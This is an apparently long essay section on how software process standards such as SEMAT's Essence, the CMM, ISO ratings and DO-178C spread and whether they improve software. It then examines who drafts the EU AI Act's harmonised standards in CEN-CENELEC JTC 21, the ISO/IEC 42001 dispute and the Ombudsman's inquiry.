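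Aranda and Wilson (2013), in *The Essence of Software Engineering*, reviewed the book in which Jacobson and four co-authors explained the kernel, and judged it by SEMAT's own goals. The book used no theory, though SEMAT had promised it, and left the subject to a working group whose web page was blank. SEMAT had also demanded experimental evaluation, but Jacobson and his co-authors relied on their own experience and ignored hundreds of published studies. The reviewers thought the kernel promoted the methodology of Jacobson's firm, despite SEMAT's opposition to fads.

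Wilson had dismissed SEMAT long before there was a kernel to review, in a short post, *Nothing to See Here, Folks---Move Along, Move Along* (2009). But the complaint about evidence is consistent with the founders' own principles, one of which requires that every claim "be subject to experimental evaluation and refutation". Jacobson and Seidewitz later explained that a complete theory would take time, and that SEMAT could begin by recording what successful methods had in common. This is sensible, but in 2009 the founders had said that a central focus on theory set SEMAT apart from earlier efforts.

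Aranda and Wilson also questioned the states. They argued that in many successful projects, requirements remain exploratory and nobody writes them down. People can also reasonably disagree about which state a project is in. The book's solution was to vote and, if the votes differed, to study the definitions and vote again. The draft's history gives some support to this objection. In 2011 the states for requirements were conceived, shared, stable, correct, testable and fulfilled, and only the first and last survived. It is hard to believe that the group was simply discovering universal stages, even though drafts are supposed to change.

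The article by Jacobson and Seidewitz drew a dozen comments on the website of ACM Queue, a magazine for practitioners. Don O'Neill, who had worked on large mission-critical systems, found the alphas simple but powerful and called SEMAT "a giant step". Bob Binder saw merit in the approach but considered talk of a paradigm shift self-serving hype, and asked for evidence that SEMAT was more than "yet another concept looking for mindshare". Ian Sommerville doubted the comparison with other kinds of engineering because software doesn't obey the laws of physics. Luis Orduz thought SEMAT was more concerned with building better methods than better software, though he hoped it would catch on.

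### How far Essence spread

Jacobson, Huang and colleagues set targets for the following three years: more than 30,000 practitioners using SEMAT's products daily, more than half of all universities with computer science departments teaching the kernel, and 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies using it on at least one project. They admitted that the numbers were not based on any empirical study, but called them achievable.

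Most of the available figures count descriptions of practices, not users. InfoQ reports about 100 descriptions, of which Jacobson's company wrote about 50. On an undated promotional page, OMG says that authors have rewritten Scrum, user stories and the Unified Process in Essence, but not how many teams use these versions. It adds that the Essence versions of some larger frameworks are "not public for copyright and trademark reasons", which is at odds with the project's aim of freeing practices from their owners.

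Some companies did adopt Essence. The reinsurer Munich Re used one set of 12 practices to assemble four ways of working, one each for exploratory, standard, maintenance and support projects. Tata Consultancy Services said it was working with SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and others to make Essence a de facto standard, though it also had a leading role in SEMAT.

Researchers introduced Essence to more than 450 undergraduates in a project course at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They reported that it could help novices structure their work, look up new practices and adapt them to their situation. This is encouraging for a teaching aid, but the researchers studied the students' difficulties and whether they found Essence useful, not whether it led to better software.

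### Why so little depended on it

Jacobson, Huang and their SEMAT colleagues wrote that big vendors would support Essence only if their own major customers did, and that without practitioners the project would be "just an intellectual exercise". But they had no way to make customers ask for it. The CMM spread much further, and its having a buyer with a large budget explains this better than the strength of its evidence does. Humphrey admitted that the evidence for the CMM was also thin when the Air Force took it up. Another possible reason for the difference is that Essence arrived when many developers had turned to agile methods and distrusted formal process.

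UML also spread without a mandate, but designers had a reason to share a notation because they exchange diagrams, and tool makers could lose sales by supporting the wrong one. Essence lacked this advantage because a team that uses its own words for the state of its requirements causes much less trouble for outsiders.

The evidence of capture is therefore mixed. One company played a large part in the drafting and stood to benefit, and SEMAT drifted from its promises about theory and experiments. But it is hard to show that this drift served the company, since good evidence would have helped it sell Essence. The damage was small in any case. Cockburn could walk away freely, whereas the testers who opposed ISO's standard feared that contracts would force it on them. But because Essence was optional, teams that might have benefited from it had little reason to try it, and few people had reason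 to fund research that might have supplied the evidence Binder asked for.

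## Whether compliance went with better software

The CMM attracted far more research than Essence, but most of it came after companies had spent heavily on ratings. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes an earlier theory that had also spread before there was good evidence for it. In 1973, Nolan inferred from the computing budgets of three firms that computing departments grow through four stages. The theory entered the textbooks, but a later review found that tests had failed to confirm most of its predictions. El Emam and Goldenson thought the CMM had held up better. Goldenson worked at the institute that wrote the CMM, though their review quotes its critics at length.

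Ratings, like other measurements, can be consistent but wrong. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows five litres too many, so the driver still runs out of fuel. Ratings of software processes were fairly consistent. Researchers had two teams independently rate the same processes under ISO/IEC 15504, and compared their agreement with what chance would produce. For example, if two teams agree on 70 percent of ratings and chance alone would give 30 percent, their agreement score is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57. About three quarters of the processes scored above 0.44, which counts as intermediate or better agreement when doctors' diagnoses are compared.

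Showing that a rating tracks quality is harder, and tests of AI models raise the same problem. Researchers have to measure the software separately from the rating, ideally by counting the faults that customers find, and compare the results with those of similar companies or projects that have a lower rating or none. They also have to work out whether following the standard makes companies better or whether good companies simply find it easier to earn certificates. The researchers who tested UML documents could decide which developers received them, but nobody can assign maturity levels at random.

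### Gains among companies that chose to take part

The institute published its first study of results in 1994. Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, asked 20 organisations that had adopted its approach early for whatever data they had. Seven dropped out, some because they could not release their data. The other 13 included Motorola, Hughes Aircraft and an Air Force logistics centre. Their results were good, but each figure came from only a few of them:

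| Measure | Organisations | Median change per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written per unit of time | 4 | 35% more | 9% to 67% |
| Defects found before testing | 3 | 22% more | 6% to 25% |
| Time to develop a product | 2 | 19% less | 15% to 23% |
| Defects reported after release | 5 | 39% fewer | 10% to 94% |

These gains are large if a company can sustain them. One organisation cut its defect reports by 39 percent a year for nine years, to about a hundredth of the original rate.

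Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their data and advised readers to treat the results as "indicators of what is possible". All the participants had had good experiences, and the figures came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. A company could also have improved one measure at the expense of another that it did not report. The second-largest productivity gain was 58 percent with reused code included and 28 percent without it.

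Later case studies had the same weakness, and *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) gives two reasons. Companies rarely publicise an improvement programme that failed. Companies with chaotic processes also seldom keep accurate records of defects or effort, so they could not document a failure. The second reason would bias the evidence even if every company were honest.

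McGibbon, Ferens and Vienneau (2007), in *A Business Case for Software Process Improvement*, gathered published results for the US Air Force. Their 26 figures for the change in defects after a company adopted the CMM or moved up a level ranged from a 6 percent increase to complete elimination. The median was a 50 percent reduction, and the middle half of the results were reductions of between 26 and 72 percent. Productivity changes ranged from a 5 percent fall to a 350 percent rise. Very few results were negative, which could mean that the CMM nearly always works or that companies mostly publish their successes. Even if every figure is accurate, the range is so wide that a customer could not predict much from learning that a supplier had moved up a level.

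McGibbon and colleagues also report that NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which based its improvements on studies of its own products rather than on the CMM, cut development costs by 55 percent and defects after release by 75 percent over seven years, mainly by reusing software. Gains of this size were therefore possible without the CMM, which lends some support to James Bach's suspicion that the CMM itself did not explain the successes credited to it.

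### Comparing projects at different levels

Statistical comparisons between projects are better evidence, because they can include projects that went badly. The best known is *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), which covers 30 products from one large information technology company. Differences between companies therefore can't explain its results.

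Harter and two co-authors found that products had fewer defects when the company built them at a higher maturity level. The additional procedures took effort, but having fewer mistakes to correct saved more effort than they added, so total effort and development time both fell. *Practice and Process* (Adler 2003), a study of how developers experience the CMM, gives the estimated effect of moving from level 1 to level 3. Lines of code per error rose by 578 percent, so errors per line fell by more than 80 percent. Development time fell by 30 percent and effort by 17 percent.

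This is the strongest evidence that a higher level was associated with better software, but the defects were ones the company found in its final rounds of testing. Fewer defects at this stage may mean better code or less thorough testing. The projects also ran from 1984 to 1996, when programming tools were improving. If most of the higher-level projects came late in this period, better tools may explain some of the gain.

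Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) studied 7,545 defects from projects at one company and found that defects were less likely to be severe when the process level was higher. This suggests that formal procedures don't catch only trivial mistakes. The benefit was smaller when the requirements were unclear, perhaps because reviewers who compare code with a vague specification can fail to notice that it does the wrong thing.

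*Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort* (Clark, 2000) used a larger sample of 161 projects and separated maturity from other influences on effort. It estimated that moving up one level reduces development effort by 4 to 11 percent. Two levels would therefore save 8 to 21 percent, a range that includes the 17 percent from Harter's study. The rough agreement between two separate analyses is encouraging. But the saving is much smaller than the early case studies suggested, probably because those companies were changing many other things too. Clark's result also concerns only effort, so it does not show whether the software was any better.

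Other comparisons were less clear. El Emam and Birk summarise a study by McGarry and colleagues of 15 projects in one organisation. It found no strong evidence that higher-rated projects performed better, although every relationship was in the expected direction. With so few projects, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another study, of 34 projects at two Indian companies, practices such as training and peer review were associated with less rework but more effort overall.

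Data from military contracts can avoid one source of bias, because the Defense Department can require contractors to report their costs and schedules even when a project goes badly. Two groups of researchers studied past Air Force contracts and found that more mature organisations generally came closer to their cost and schedule targets. This is useful to a buyer whose main complaint is late delivery, as the Air Force's was. But a contractor can also meet a target by negotiating a generous one, and a project that finishes on time can still produce poor software.

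In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four outsourcing companies at level 5, the highest rating. They counted the defects that customers found in the first three months of use. They tested program size, staff skill, requirements changes, schedule pressure and several other factors, and found that only size affected the results. A program that was 1 percent larger took 0.61 percent more effort and had 0.3 percent more defects.

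Agrawal and Chari concluded that level 5 processes had made results more uniform, so that factors such as staff skill no longer mattered much. They may be right, but they had no lower-level projects for comparison and relied on error rates that other researchers had published for other data. The sample was also too small and too uniform to rule out those factors. Customers changed their requirements only seven times per project on average, so the study could show little about projects whose requirements keep changing. The companies also supplied the data and chose which projects to include.

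The projects also varied in quality. Agrawal and Chari's formula predicts about 16 defects for a program of 100,000 lines, but its predictions were off by about half on average, and size explained only 32 percent of the variation in defects. A customer who knew the program's size and that the supplier was at level 5 therefore still knew rather little about how many defects to expect.

A customer most needs to know how often a supplier at level 1 delivers better software than one at level 3. Capers Jones, a consultant with data on thousands of projects, published a comparison in CrossTalk (2014) that seems to leave little room for this, but the three projects he compared differed in much more than their ratings. For programs of about 53,000 lines, he put the defects remaining at delivery at 28 for a project at level 5, 347 at level 3 and 725 at level 1. He had labelled these projects excellent,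 average and poor. The excellent one had an experienced team that inspected its designs and code, while the poor one had an inexperienced team that did not.

Jones produced these figures with his own estimating tool and gave only one for each level, so they can't show how much results vary within a level. He has also disclosed that he worked with two of CMMI's creators and had an Air Force contract to study the benefits of moving up the levels. Even so, his article lists CMMI levels among the "minor factors" that help less than reusing well-tested components.

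### ISO ratings and certificates

ISO/IEC 15504 rates individual processes, such as design or testing, whereas a CMM level describes a whole organisation. El Emam and Birk used assessments that companies carried out over two years in an international trial of the draft standard. They compared the ratings of three processes (design, coding, and integration and testing) with six measures of project performance, such as keeping to budget and satisfying customers. They counted a link only if the correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

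In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, 7 of the 18 possible links met this standard, and 5 of the 7 involved design. In smaller organisations only one link did, the one between the design rating and meeting the schedule. In a related study of how companies analyse requirements, El Emam and Birk again found a strong link with productivity in larger organisations and weak evidence of a link in smaller ones.

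These results give the ratings some support, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between projects. The performance measures also came from questionnaires. A manager who is proud of the design process may rate the project favourably too, which would produce a correlation even if the software was ordinary.

The weak results for small organisations could mean that the ratings do not suit them, or that formal processes matter less when everyone can talk to everyone else. Other studies that El Emam and Birk cite disagree about whether size matters. If it does, requiring every bidder to have a rating is hard on small firms both because of the cost and because the rating may be a poor measure of their work.

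The evidence on ISO 9001 in software is thin. Kelly's *Final roundup of facts from Capers Jones* reports Jones's view that there was no evidence of better software quality at companies that adopted the ISO 9000 family. That does not show that the standards do not work, and Kelly does not say how hard anyone had looked for such evidence.

The research on ISO 9001 in business generally is better. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and among the surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Matching makes this stronger evidence than success stories, although companies that seek a certificate may already be more ambitious in ways the researchers couldn't see.

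Levine and Toffel did not measure whether the companies' products improved, and higher sales don't show that they did. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, a certificate will increase sales even when the product stays the same. The certificate would still be a good investment for the company, but part of the return would be sales taken from uncertified rivals.

A certificate is also weak evidence of what happens between audits. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, differed in how closely they followed it in their daily work, and that those that followed it more closely had better environmental results. This suggests that the standard's content can be useful even when the certificate is a poor guide to who is using it.

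### What happens when the reward grows

Adler reports that the share of assessed organisations at level 1 fell from about 80 percent in 1987–1991 to 19 percent between 1998 and August 2002. Over the same years, more buyers began to demand ratings. Adler warns that the sample changed over time and was never representative. If the fall was real, it could reflect better work, better preparation for assessments, or both.

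Kolind and Wastell (1997), in *The SEI's Capability Maturity Model*, give two examples of how pressure can spoil a measurement. They interviewed staff at six British companies that had considered the CMM, five of which rejected it. A bank with 1,500 developers had tied bonuses to its performance figures, and staff began "fudging" them to earn more, so the bank couldn't use them to find where it needed to improve. At a telecommunications company, the push for an assessment came from outside after a merger. The assessment became a political exercise, and only a handful of people read the final report. Six companies are too few to show how common this was, and Kolind and Wastell put more weight on the lack of an engineering culture.

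Adler's findings were more positive in four fairly mature units of a large software consulting firm. Developers had lost some of their independence, and some found the procedures oppressive, but many accepted them as a useful way for large teams to work together. The units' ratings seem to have reflected what people did. This counts against the view that commercial pressure always turns a process standard into paperwork, although Adler also saw the pressure for profit distort the process.

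A simple model with invented figures shows why a rating may become less informative as more depends on it. Suppose a company's assessment score is the real quality of its work plus the points it earns from paperwork that doesn't improve the software. Some companies are better at such paperwork, perhaps because they have a department for it. A larger reward for a high score justifies more effort on paperwork, so the paperwork points equal the company's paperwork skill multiplied by the size of the reward.

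Company A has a quality of 60 and a paperwork skill of 0, while company B has a quality of 50 and a paperwork skill of 8. With no reward, A scores 60 and B scores 50. With a reward of 1, A still leads 60 to 58. With a reward of 2, B wins 66 to 60, although neither company's software has changed.

Now suppose there are many companies, and that quality and paperwork skill are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the reward is *r*, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + *r*²). The last column of the table shows how often a buyer would get the better software by taking two companies at random and choosing the one with the higher score. Choosing by coin toss would succeed 50 percent of the time.

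| Reward | Correlation between score and quality | Chance of picking the better company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 58% |

The decline is slower if companies that write good software also tend to be good at paperwork. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two skills, a reward of 2 leaves the correlation between score and quality at 0.76 instead of 0.45. Assessors can also slow the decline by giving less credit for documents and more for what they see in the software.

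The reward may improve the software too. If it led every company to raise its real quality by 5 points, the correlations in the table would stay the same, but every buyer would get better software. A mandate can therefore improve software on average while making the rating a worse guide to any particular supplier. This is one reason the Defense Department may have been right to ask for ratings, even though they are a weak tool for choosing suppliers.

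The model also implies that a correlation may not hold after buyers change how they use a rating. Harter's 30 products and the Air Force contracts date from before the Defense Department's 1999 rule on level 3, although some buyers were already asking for ratings. The level 5 outsourcing companies worked under much stronger commercial pressure, but Agrawal and Chari had no lower-rated projects for comparison.

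Higher ratings probably went with fewer defects and somewhat less effort, at least in larger organisations willing to share their data. There is much less reason to expect the same from a supplier that earns level 3 because a contract requires it. None of these studies compares companies that sought a rating to improve their work with companies that needed one to win business, the comparison that matters most to a buyer considering a mandate.

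### Aviation's stricter standard

The process standard for software in civil aircraft, DO-178C, is far more demanding. RTCA, an American non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in 2011 to replace a 1992 version. Manufacturers, their suppliers and regulators all helped write it, so industry involvement did not prevent a strict result. Regulators accept other ways of showing that software is safe, but nearly all makers of airliners use this one.

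The requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could cause a crash is level A and must satisfy 71 objectives, some of which someone other than the developer must check. Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26.

The testing rules show how strict level A is. Suppose a program should deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Under a weak rule, testers might only have to run every line of code, which they could do in a single test with both conditions true. At level A they also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes two more tests, one with the wheels on the ground but the lever untouched, and one with the lever pulled while the aircraft is in the air.

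DO-178C also differs from the CMM in that assessors examine the requirements, code and test results for the particular software that will fly, so a supplier can't rely on the record of its best division. This should make it harder to earn approval through paperwork alone, although the standard requires a lot of it.

Airliner software has a very good safety record. Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to code that failed to do what its requirements specified. But there have been serious incidents. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice, and more than 100 people were injured. One of its computers had sent false data, which the flight control software failed to filter out.

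It is hard to say how much the standard contributed to this record. Nearly all airliner makers follow it, so there is no comparison group. Aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots, and manufacturers tend to reuse designs that have worked before. Independent investigators study accidents, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. A manufacturer that sells unsafe software risks ruinous losses. Any of these could account for much of the record, and crashes are so rare that even a large improvement from a new edition of the standard would be hard to detect.

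The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, exposed a different limit. Software repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. DO-178C is mainly a way of checking that code meets its requirements, and leaves the safety of those requirements to other parts of the approval process. The code largely did what Boeing had specified. The fatal mistake was in the specification, which let the software act on one sensor and gave it so much power over the aircraft.

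## Who writes Europe's standards for high-risk AI

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as one way for a manufacturer to show that its software is safe. The European Union is giving technical standards a similar role under the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Apart from a few bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies that put such systems on the market, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks, keep records and control the quality of their data. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

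### From the law to the standard

European product law has used this procedure since 1985. The European Commission described it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Legislators write only the "essential requirements". The Commission then asks a recognised European standards body for a standard that supports them, known as a harmonised standard. When the text is ready, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then has the presumption of conformity.

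For AI, the Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. As at ISO, individual experts write the drafts in working groups, and the national organisations vote on them.

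Article 17 of the Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. If the company follows a cited standard on quality management, the authorities presume that it meets Article 17. It may use other procedures, but then it has to show that they satisfy the law. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so a cited standard offers them legal certainty that they could not easily get elsewhere.

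The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them. It has also held that the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring". Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission can't rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse to cite a standard. No public authority had a comparable chance to check UML, Essence or ISO's testing standard against a law.

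*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Specifying how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women is harder than specifying how much force a toy part must withstand, because the answer depends partly on what a society will tolerate. The Act requires the risk that remains after safety measures to be "acceptable", and whoever drafts the standard can influence what that means. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in her letter opening an inquiry into the process, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

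### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, which appeared in January 2025, the Brussels campaign group compiled its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom others had described as members, along with a few from conference programmes and similar sources. They found 143 people:

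| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, not counting former employees.

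The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. Although the group saw no reason to expect a bias, some kinds of members may be more likely than others to advertise their membership online. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a ministry official does.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. The Commission accepted that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official figures, but a task group within JTC 21 was working on some.

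That task group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how the questionnaire defined each group.

Both counts could have been made in good faith, because "independents" may include freelance consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with corporations. Moving seven of the 24 consultants to the other group would reverse the narrow corporate majority it found, leaving 71 people from corporations and consultancies and 72 others.

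Uneven response rates could also explain the difference, since people who worry about who is on a committee may well be more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose JTC 21 has 200 experts, 110 from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second return the questionnaire, the first group will provide 44 answers and the second 54. The second group would then make up 45 percent of the committee but 55 percent of the answers.

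### Influence without a majority

A narrow majority matters little in a working group that decides by consensus, and the people on the list don't all participate equally. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and that "it is maximum five" who write the standards. A few people with enough time could shape a text that the rest of the committee barely follows.

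Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained how drafting favours large companies. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change. Rational had the same advantage when it brought OMG a finished draft of UML.

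A multinational can also join the national standards body of each country where it has an office. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until they turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw experts from one company support each other's comments while representing different countries. Consultants don't have to publicly declare who pays them, which makes such coordination hard to detect.

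Some national bodies publish the membership of the committees that decide their votes, and these lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society accounted for 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee has agreed on, although another anonymous expert said that a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object". Microsoft also hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that hosting rotates between national bodies and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. Hosting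 or sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence of influence in any case.

Other interests are better represented in JTC 21 than they were in the software cases. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, provides the convenor of the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This position is powerful because convenors judge when a group has reached consensus. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Several civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were influencing the drafting.

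But these organisations can't vote when the national bodies decide. They also have fewer people and less experience. One participant from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents, while some other delegates had worked on standards for twenty years. Experts generally cover their own travel and hotel costs, and such costs also kept many testers away from ISO's meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of the most striking quotations in its report are anonymous. But the report also names Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, as a source, and he had no obvious reason to discredit his own committee. He said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit organisations, and that many participants prefer standards "that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". If those participants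 succeeded in weakening the standards, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The report shows many opportunities for influence but gives few examples of a company getting its wording into a draft over others' objections.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the process open or balanced enough. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what CEN and CENELEC produce, which seemed hard to reconcile with the court rulings.

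In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the finished standards, but it rejected most demands for openness. It said it did not hold a list of the experts' employers. Even the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the court's ruling on public access to standards does not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing these papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards.

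The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the necessary expertise with them. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, because a Microsoft engineer could still sit on a working group if the public knew who employed them.

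The secrecy rules are somewhat narrower than the complainant suggested. *Bias baked in* quotes CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal anyone's identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which the Commission reproduces, applies only when people use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Many policy seminars have a similar rule. But outsiders still can't find out who argued for what, because another CEN and CENELEC rule keeps working documents within the participating bodies, and the minutes are not public.

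Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said the Commission's answers had clarified several points, but transparency remained a problem. The Court of Justice had never decided whether an overriding public interest might require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss which legal instruments the Commission could use to require more openness.

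The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The headline of her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasized this request.

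The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission. She assessed the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN, CENELEC or the companies, so her decision is not a finding that JTC 21 is balanced.

### A standard that industry favoured and the Commission refused

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest case of companies pressing for a particular text. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to oversee its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. As with ISO 9001, the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not show that any particular AI model is safe or accurate. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering several of its AI services, and Anthropic announced one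 in January 2025.

Companies that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved money if it had also satisfied Article 17. An expert who worked on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it that way. The standard came from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, which a Huawei vice president chaired. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited it there, and she also became the editor of JTC 21's quality management project.

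The companies also had a respectable argument for using international standards. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with their international counterparts to give priority to international standards that meet European needs. At the end of 2023, 35 percent of CEN's standards and 81 percent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. A company that sells in many countries benefits from following one set of procedures, and so do the customers who would otherwise pay for the duplication.

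But ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the law. Hallensleben explained that it deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. The European Commission's main objection, set out in its January 2025 response, was that ISO understands "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the company with the hiring software finds that its product wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. It expects lawsuits and bad publicity to cost €200,000, while fixing the fault would cost €1 million. If the company considers only the risk to itself, it will leave the fault alone. If it has to reduce the risk to applicants to an acceptable level, the €200,000 doesn't affect that duty. A well-intentioned company could protect applicants under either definition, but only the second would require it to.

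The expert on both committees said that nobody at the international level had challenged ISO's definition until JTC 21 looked at it with a regulation in mind. The expert also said that ISO and IEC texts often contain recommendations instead of requirements because of lobbying by technology companies, and that only requirements help give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 agreed to start its own project. The experts would go through the international text line by line, changing only what didn't fit the Act.

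The result, EN 18286, is a compromise. Its October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes many definitions from ISO's common template for management standards and includes an annex that matches its sections to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse much of their paperwork. But the draft also includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters added notes to ISO's definition of an interested party, extending it to people affected by an AI system and bodies that protect fundamental rights.

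Carpenter and Moss's test is easier to apply here than in the software cases, because the Act supplies a specific public purpose. Using ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have moved the standard away from that purpose, and at least one insider says large companies pushed for this. Their intent is less certain, since they could have wanted a single international standard without wanting weaker protection. Either way, they did not get what they wanted. The Commission could check the proposed standard against a law and reject it, a power that the testers who objected to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 lacked.

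### The shortcut and the first European standard

The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected, without offering direct evidence, that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. By late 2025, other standards were further behind.

A European standard normally goes through two votes. The first follows a public Enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments from anyone interested. The committee revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the final text. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures:

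- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them "for information and final comments".
- If the first vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The second measure could do more harm. Suppose ANEC noticed during the Enquiry that a draft on bias ignored disabled people. If enough national bodies had voted yes, the standard could be published with the gap, and companies could rely on that text until JTC 21 produced a new edition. Companies that had already complied might then resist the change.

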